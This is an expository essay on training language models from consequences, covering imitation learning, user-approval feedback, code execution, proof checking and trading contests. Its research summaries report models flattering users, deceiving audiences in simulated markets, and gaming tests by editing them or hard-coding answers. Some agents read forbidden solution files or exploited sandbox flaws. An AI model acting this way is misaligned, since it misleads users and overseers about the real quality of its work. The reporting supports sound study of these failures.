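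Feedback alone may not be enough if a model still treats its own choices as the expert's. Ortega and colleagues also consider a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out three quarters of the time and the others one quarter. The recorded expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model copying the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine. But the expert plays a machine six times as often when it is the best one. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, so they double after the loss. In two of three sample runs of twenty plays each, a model that made this error mostly played a wrong machine. With the correct update, the model tried more machines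 and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

Training can remove the extra factor if an expert is available. The model picks a box, and the pick goes into its memory. The expert, who knows where the prize is, then reveals the right box. The model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, not on its own pick. The model also has to predict what its box contains, and it learns to give the prize a probability of 0.5 because the boxes it picks hold the prize only half the time. Old recordings can't replace the expert, because if the model picks box 2 and the recording has box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after box 2.

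Douglas and colleagues show that a model does not need the expert if it can act and then train on the results. One of their examples has a different hidden variable, the player's skill. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later, and everything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then correctly choose diamonds in the other two rounds.

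Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The model always wins when it starts with a diamond and wins half the time when it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the best policy and also removes the two-box delusion. They suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning turns text predictors into better assistants.

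Current models have a related weakness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and found that they made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the prompt. Telling them to check their work did not fully fix this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped a lot, but that works only for tasks that don't depend on older steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason before they answer. One plausible explanation is that a page of wrong sums suggests a careless writer, so a model trained to predict text should expect another wrong sum. But reasoning also lets a model work out each step afresh, so the fact that it removes the effect doesn't confirm this explanation.

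### Learning to experiment from records

A model trained on records may still be able to learn about causes. Pearl has argued something close to the opposite, that a system fitted to observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that records can contain more than observations. A paper about an experiment, for example, describes an intervention, even if the reader didn't carry it out. A model could learn from such papers how to experiment, and then use the method when it gets the chance to act.

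They tested this with five variables connected by a new set of causal links in each episode. A programmed expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then used what it found to maximize a chosen variable. A network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test the network had to raise E in systems where D was the strongest influence on it.

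The network came close to the best possible reward. Its actions matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far or following correlations. It needed to act during the test, because watching the variables change was not enough. In a version with ten variables and a cue to which five mattered, it limited its experiments to those five, even when that combination of five had not appeared in training.

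The result doesn't contradict the two-box example, because the expert in that example acts on a tip that the recordings leave out. The expert in the five-variable recordings starts with no more information than the network and acts on results that are available to both. If the two-box expert had shaken each box before opening one, and the recordings had included the sound, a model could have learned to shake the boxes. Text contains both kinds of record. A debugging log lists what the programmer tried and what happened, while a polished answer leaves out most of how its author came to know it.

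Explanations also help. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, a puzzle in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the correct object. The prompt contained four solved examples, in which only two of the three properties mattered. The model could solve puzzles that depended on the third property only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. These were small, tidy systems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues still expect training through action to produce more robust strategies. A model can make little use of a strategy for experimenting until it has tools that let it change something.

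### Functional grounding

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the two kinds of training, using a language model that was small even then. It defines functional grounding as matching a system's internal symbols to the workings of an environment, so that the system can use them to get things done there. This grounding is relative to one environment, which can be simulated and can consist entirely of text. The definition does not address whether the words refer to anything outside that environment.

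The environment was a simulated room full of objects, described in sentences. The model, Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, received a goal, such as going to a particular object, and chose among six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". It scored each command by the probability it assigned to the command's words. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights according to whether the model reached the goal. The average success rate reached 0.8 after 250,000 steps. A version without most of what Flan-T5 had learned from text was still under 0.2 after 1.5 million steps, so learning from text greatly reduced the trial and error needed.

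For one navigation task, Carta and colleagues compared learning by acting with learning by imitation, using 400,000 steps for each.

| Training | Success, familiar words | Success, invented object names |
|---|---|---|
| Acting, with reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Imitating a program that always succeeds | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Imitating the model trained by acting | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 0.30 | not given |

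The model that copied a perfect teacher did worse than the one that learned from its own attempts. This is probably because the teacher never got lost, so its recordings included no examples of how to recover.

Through reinforcement learning, the model had linked particular English phrases to results in the room, but these links mostly didn't extend to other phrases with the same meaning. When the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success across the training tasks fell to 0.12. On the navigation task in French, a language Flan-T5 had seen in its original training, success was 0.02, far below random choice.

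### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at reaching many goals contains a world model, however it was trained. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Goals consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate each of these probabilities. If $p$ is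 the true value and $q$ the estimate,

$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has probability one half and an agent does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to about 0.14. If it does as well as possible on goals with up to 5,001 sub-goals, the bound falls to 0.01.

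In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, which are roughly to make a lever work at least seven times in ten tries or to make it work fewer than seven times. Its first move shows which goal it chose, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. Repeating this with different thresholds narrows down how often the lever works.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent's estimates can have large relative errors for rare events. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. However, in experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

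Full visibility is the least realistic of these assumptions for a connected model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomise, and requires less general ability. Neither version shows that today's language models meet the conditions. The theorems imply only that a model this capable in some environment would have learned how that environment responds to actions, whether from text, trial and error or both.

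### When approval is the only result

When someone takes a model's advice about a landlord or a headache, the model's developer rarely finds out what happened. The developer mostly learns what the user thought of the answer, through signals such as a thumbs-up, a preference between two drafts or continued use of the product. Users usually give this feedback before they know whether the advice worked.

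OpenAI learned what this can miss in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

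The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The company called this an early assessment, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem.

Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The small group of users who tried it liked it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

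Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, later measured how far users' approval can diverge from accuracy by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. More flattery didn't raise ratings above the ordinary model's, so the gap came from users marking down the version that resisted pushback.

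In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Users' ratings do reflect some harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that they were lower where the assistant had distorted users' value judgements or actions. Those conversations often contained signs of regret. Ratings didn't drop where users had adopted false beliefs, apparently because the users hadn't noticed. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

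### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that models should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They call the usual human ratings "human prejudgement" because people score an action without seeing what it causes. A model trained on these ratings can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded rewards", which are scores from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They use "grounded" to describe where a score comes from, which is a separate matter from how words get their meaning.

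People can still supply the score. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is measuring a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging. The two-box example supports part of this argument, since opening the box provides information that copying does not. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Few environments give feedback as exact as a proof checker's, although tests of computer code come close.

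Most measurable results are quick proxies for a slower result that people care about. For example, a tutor can raise exam scores by drilling old questions, even if students don't understand the subject any better. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* lists profit, sales and "likes" among possible rewards. A like is a real event in the environment, but it is also a reader's approval, so it is hard to tell apart from the thumbs-up that OpenAI had added to its training.

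El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Real customers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, or may punish deception later, but a reward based on immediate sales wouldn't reflect later punishment.

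Silver and Sutton anticipate some of this. In their proposal, a second network turns a user's goal, such as getting fitter, into a mixture of measurements, and the mixture then changes with the user's satisfaction. If the assistant pursues a number in a harmful way, signs of human concern should lead to a correction. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other, but concede that it guarantees nothing.

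The proposal again relies on users' approval in the end, though they have better evidence than a reader has just after reading an answer. A student who fails a Spanish exam will notice that the pleasant lessons didn't work. But if a health assistant improves someone's heart rate and sleep while harming something that nobody measures, the user may stay satisfied, in which case the mixture won't change.

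## Code: fast and exact answers

A model that writes programs can run them and get back an output or an error message, often within seconds. This makes code one of the easiest environments for training a model on results instead of users' approval.

### The execution loop

Suppose the owner of the silver bars keeps an inventory file with seven lines, each reading "1 oz". A model asked for the total writes a Python program that reads the lines and adds them up. When the harness runs it, Python stops with a TypeError because the program tried to add text to a number. The error message gives the line of code that failed. The model's second version tries to convert each entry to a whole number first, and Python stops with a ValueError that quotes the entry it couldn't convert, "1 oz". The third version removes the unit before converting and prints 7.

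The model writes a program, runs it, reads the output and revises the code until the program works or the model stops. But if one line had read "31 g", which is about one troy ounce, the third version would have printed 37 without raising an error. The output shows what a program did, which may not be what its owner wanted. Programmers therefore write tests, which run the code on inputs with known answers and check whether the results match.

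This feedback is cheap as well as quick. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran coding agents 2,225 times for about $2,500, or a little over a dollar per run. The feedback also has very little noise, unless the program depends on something like the clock or a random number.

A developer can also reset the environment. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes packing software projects into more than 35,000 container images, each holding a project's files and everything needed to run its tests. Every container started from the same image begins in the same state, so a model can delete half the files in one attempt without affecting the next. For simpler programs, Meta has a service that runs tens of thousands of code snippets per second.

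### Training on test results

Because attempts are cheap and can start from the same state, a developer can have a model try one problem several times and compare the results. This is the idea behind Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

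where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}\approx0.484$. Each pass gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484\approx+1.29$, and each failure gets $-0.375/0.484\approx-0.77$. As in REINFORCE, training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless command in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the command that fixed the bug. Such errors average out over many attempts.

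If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meta's training set had 12,600 software problems, including 5,700 that an earlier version of the model had failed to solve in at least 32 attempts each. The team added the hidden tests to the prompts for those 5,700 problems as hints, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training.

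Meta also stopped dividing by $\sigma$. When one attempt in eight passes, the division roughly triples that attempt's advantage, from 0.875 to 2.65. When four pass, it only doubles their advantages, from 0.5 to 1. This gives extra weight to problems that the model almost never or almost always solves, which *CWM* describes as a bias.

### Learning what each line does

A test result covers a whole program, while an execution trace records the values of the program's variables before and after each line. If a function receives $x=3$ and its first line is `y = x + 1`, the trace shows that $y$ became 4. Meta's team collected traces from over 120 million Python functions and trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model to predict them. The traces cover local variables but leave out effects outside the program.

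In smaller models with 8 billion parameters, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy at predicting the outputs of short programs from 44.6% to 73.9%. It made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where the model solved 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. Knowing what each line does apparently helps little with deciding which one to change. Adding recordings of agents searching, editing and testing code raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 22.1%.

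*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the full-sized model's errors. The model correctly predicted every result in a small set of programs that applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other non-text data. With text, accuracy fell from 75% for two functions in a row to 25% for five. The cause appears to be tokenization. The tokenizer encodes "-." as one token when it stands alone, but splits the characters and merges them with their neighbours inside "a-.-.b", so the model can't easily detect that the second string contains the first.

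Rahmani also had the model follow programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because it recalled the next command incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles.

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, made these predictions more flexible by training models to jump to a chosen line and predict the variables there. The models predict the next state with over 90% accuracy. They can also work backwards from a result to a possible input, although many inputs may fit. For example, a sorted list could have started in any order.

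*MLE-World* (2026) predicts the final output of a machine-learning experiment without predicting the intermediate steps. Such an experiment can take far longer to run than a short function. The training data include failed runs because a model trained only on working programs is least accurate on buggy ones. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent writes its model of the environment as a Python program that it can run and correct.

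A model can save time by predicting a program's output instead of running it, but the prediction depends on the model's existing assumptions about the program. If those assumptions are wrong, the model has to run the program to detect the error.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers give the most exact feedback. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author states a theorem and writes a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and otherwise reports where the proof fails. A proof that a sorting program works covers every possible list, while tests might cover a thousand.

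Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the computer-checkable version in Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents verified known mathematics and didn't discover a new result, as TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* emphasises.

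The agents' first attempts failed even though Lean's feedback was just as exact. They lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but the agents also needed a way to choose what to prove next.

Even a proof that Lean accepts may not establish what its readers think it does. Lean lets authors leave gaps, marked with the word "sorry", and add axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no such gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A theorem's formal statement can also be wrong. If it mistakenly required $n$ to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be easy to prove because no such $n$ exists. Anthropic therefore used a separate program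 to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

Mistakes in the statement are a particular risk when a model also translates the problem. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that Axiom Math's AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. Lean can check the proof but not whether the translation means the same as the original.

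The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is far longer than Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts it at 15,000 pages. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. One participant in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought people had no hope of formalizing such a long proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI. They thought AI might soon do a decent job of it, because the arguments need much less advanced machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem.

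### Watching a simulation as it runs

Engineers often use programs to simulate physical systems, such as a magnet that holds an object in the air. A coding agent usually sees the output only after the simulation ends. If the object starts to swing wildly in the first second, the rest of the run may be useless, and the final numbers may not show what went wrong.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, built a system called EmbodiedAct that receives data throughout a simulation. It can stop the run, change a setting and start again. This is closed-loop control, which means measuring the effects of actions and correcting them along the way. Open-loop control lacks this feedback. A normal coding agent corrects its program between runs but receives no data during them. Despite its name, EmbodiedAct has no physical body, only a richer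 connection to the engineering software MATLAB.

The researchers tested several versions with GPT-5.2 on 45 engineering design tasks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 48.0 |
| Ordinary code, with output after each run | 55.4 |
| EmbodiedAct | 70.6 |
| EmbodiedAct without monitoring during the run | 56.5 |
| EmbodiedAct without revising the overall plan | 65.0 |

Without monitoring, EmbodiedAct did only slightly better than ordinary code, so access to MATLAB's specialised tools explains little of the gain. But turning off the monitoring also turned off the system's quick repairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a problem from the effect of fixing it promptly.

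The benefit was smaller on 107 textbook science problems, where GPT-5.2 scored 49.5% with ordinary code and 54.2% with EmbodiedAct. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with ordinary code (44.9%) than with text alone (56.1%), and did best with EmbodiedAct (60.8%).

A simulator also contains simplifications and errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may find a design that works only because of those errors and would be unsafe if built. Closer monitoring wouldn't reveal this, because everything the agent sees comes from the same simulator.

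### Passing the tests without solving the task

Tests are proxies too, and they check only a few cases of the behavior the programmer wanted. Reward hacking is getting a good score on such a check without doing the intended task. It is hard to count because a cheat and a real solution can both pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. For example, a model might be told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from larger software projects with one expected answer changed, and 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or wrote code that recognised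 the test and returned the expected answer.

When Roth and colleagues later ran four newer models on these impossible tasks, the models cheated 78 to 100% of the time. In their own experiment, the researchers put the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder called "admin", with a note explaining what the files were for, and monitored whether agents opened them. With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to read the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

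The rates without a warning are hard to interpret, because an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to read files in its own workspace. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. GLM-5.2's behaviour in another run is harder to excuse, because it had been told not to read the folder's contents. It ran the files and reasoned that this might not count as reading.

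Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible tests with hidden ones across 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combined features as a real user would. If $s_{\text{val}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ are the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta=s_{\text{val}}-s_{\text{test}}$$

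The size of this gap needed to put a run among the worst tenth grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, instead made a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

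Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ a reward hacking gap, but they found that deliberate cheating was rare. In one database program, every feature worked alone but many failed in combination, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent may have been unable to do better. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

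Software maintainers also reject many AI-written changes that pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests still weren't good enough to accept. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to respond to reviewers.

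Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. A model trained on such tests would lose reward for some correct programs and gain it for some bad ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

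Training may be one reason models look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models new problems in an environment with no leaked answers, and nearly all the models still searched for them. They looked for the official fix in the project's history, then in its internal storage, then in the rest of the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments where the answer was available. That is plausible, since the group-relative formula rewards a copied answer as much as an original one, but observing finished models can't establish what happened in their training.

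Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

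*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Researchers have tried several countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | Only from 66% to 54% on larger projects |
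| Hiding the tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Successful cheating fell to near zero | Models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only (Zhong and colleagues) | Models couldn't edit the tests | They could still write code to fit them |
| Letting the model stop and ask for help (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Adding visible tests that combine features (Zhao and colleagues) | The gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9 | The gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points |

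The option to stop gives the model an acceptable way to end a task it can't complete, which most tests don't offer, without making cheating any harder. Detailed prohibitions work well for shortcuts a developer has thought of, but Roth and colleagues consider the general warning more realistic because developers rarely know all the shortcuts in advance.

### Where the closed world ends

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container with no network access, where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Much of what makes code easy to learn from depends on that isolation. The same command can delete records from a practice database or a company's live database, depending only on the address and password in the harness's settings.

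Suppose a program sends a broker an order for three ounces of silver, and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The broker may never have received the order, or may have filled it without the confirmation getting through. In a sandbox, the model can just run the program again, but here that could buy another three ounces. Programmers often give each order a unique number so that the broker's system can ignore duplicates, but this works only if that system supports it.

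Shared databases cause a different problem. If two shops' programs both read that seven bars are in stock, and each sells one and writes back six, the database will show six bars when only five are left. Each program can pass every test when it runs alone. To find the error, a test has to run both at once, and even then the error may appear only with certain timing.

Developers can put imitations of outside services in a sandbox, but then the tests show only how a program works with the imitation. Agents sometimes create these imitations themselves. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software that needed outside packages, some of which were missing. Some agents wrote replacements, without which the tests would have failed. Telling agents not to do this reduced it but didn't stop it.

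Resetting a container restores the files inside it, but it can't recall an email or restore records the program deleted from someone else's database. The container's isolation can also fail. Roth and colleagues cite reports of models that used previously unknown vulnerabilities to hack their own test environments. A mistake on another company's computer affects people who never agreed to the experiment, and the model may receive only a message that its command succeeded.

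## Markets: noisy answers from a world that reacts

A model that places a trade can see within minutes whether the trade is making or losing money. This feedback is much harder to learn from than the result of a software test, because most of a short-term gain or loss is noise.

### What a trading model receives

From October 18 to November 3, 2025, the startup Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received a new prompt every two or three minutes with recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, along with its cash, total return and open positions. The prompt included no news and no record of the model's earlier decisions, except its plans for positions it still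 held. The model replied with a coin, a direction, an amount, a confidence score and a plan for when to sell.

The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin. These contracts allow leverage, so a trader can hold a position larger than the deposit behind it. With twentyfold leverage, a 1% move in the wrong direction costs 20% of the deposit.

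On October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet about $67,000 on bitcoin rising, with an account worth about $10,300. It planned to take profit at $111,000 per coin and cut losses at $106,361. For almost 16 hours, the harness repeatedly prompted the model for a decision, and the model chose to hold 443 times in a row. Bitcoin then reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically, with a gain of about $1,800 before fees.

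It is hard to know what to learn from that gain. Bitcoin had risen by a little under 3%, so anyone who bet on it would have made money, whatever their reason. A training method that used the profit as a reward would reinforce the purchase, its large size and all 443 decisions to wait, even though Claude finished the season down by roughly a third.

A small trader also learns little by trading that it couldn't learn by watching. Prices are public, so a model that buys bitcoin can see what every other coin would have earned, whereas the model with the two boxes had to open a box to find out what was in it. Trading only adds information about fees, the prices the model can get and how other traders respond.

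In Nof1's early runs, fees wiped out the many tiny gains the models took. Nof1's staff rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. The staff had learned from the losses, but the models' weights stayed the same. The staff also found that several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order. In a version that allowed only three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued a meaningless change of plan and went back to holding, much as coding agents satisfy a test without doing the task.

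### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its average gain with how much its gains vary:

$$S=\frac{\bar R-R_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average yearly return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe asset such as short-term government debt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly difference between the two returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 1. A strategy that sustains that ratio for years is doing well.

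The next step is to compare the average gain with the error that chance alone would produce. After $T$ years, that error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which gives the t-statistic

$$t\approx\frac{\bar R-R_f}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=S\sqrt{T}$$

Researchers conventionally take a result seriously when $t$ reaches about 2, because luck alone would produce a value that far from zero only about 5% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach an expected $t$ of 2. Over 17 days, or 0.047 years, its expected $t$ is about 0.2. To reach 2 in that time, it would need a ratio above 9.

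Checking the account every three minutes doesn't help. It gives thousands of results instead of one, but each is much noisier relative to the average gain, and the two effects cancel out. A strategy that makes many good, independent bets can reach $t=2$ sooner, but only because it has a higher Sharpe ratio.

Suppose a trader with a ratio of 1 competes for 17 days against a trader with no skill who takes the same amount of risk. If their results are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the better trader earns more only about 56% of the time, so reinforcement learning based on that contest would reward the wrong trader about 44% of the time. With code, developers average out such errors by running many attempts from the same starting state. But a thousand copies of a model trading over the same 17 days would all face the same price movements, so they would provide far less evidence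 than a thousand separate 17-day periods. Four years of trading would provide more evidence, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

### Trading contests

Published accounts give different final balances for Alpha Arena. The gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* match those in a Chinese review of the contest, 金科之家网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* uses figures from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, which differ from these for the four models that lost money.

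| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The balances could differ because they were recorded at different times, if the losing models still had open positions, but neither report explains the difference. Both reports list the same two winners and put GPT-5 last. By Protos' figures, the six models together lost 28% of their money.

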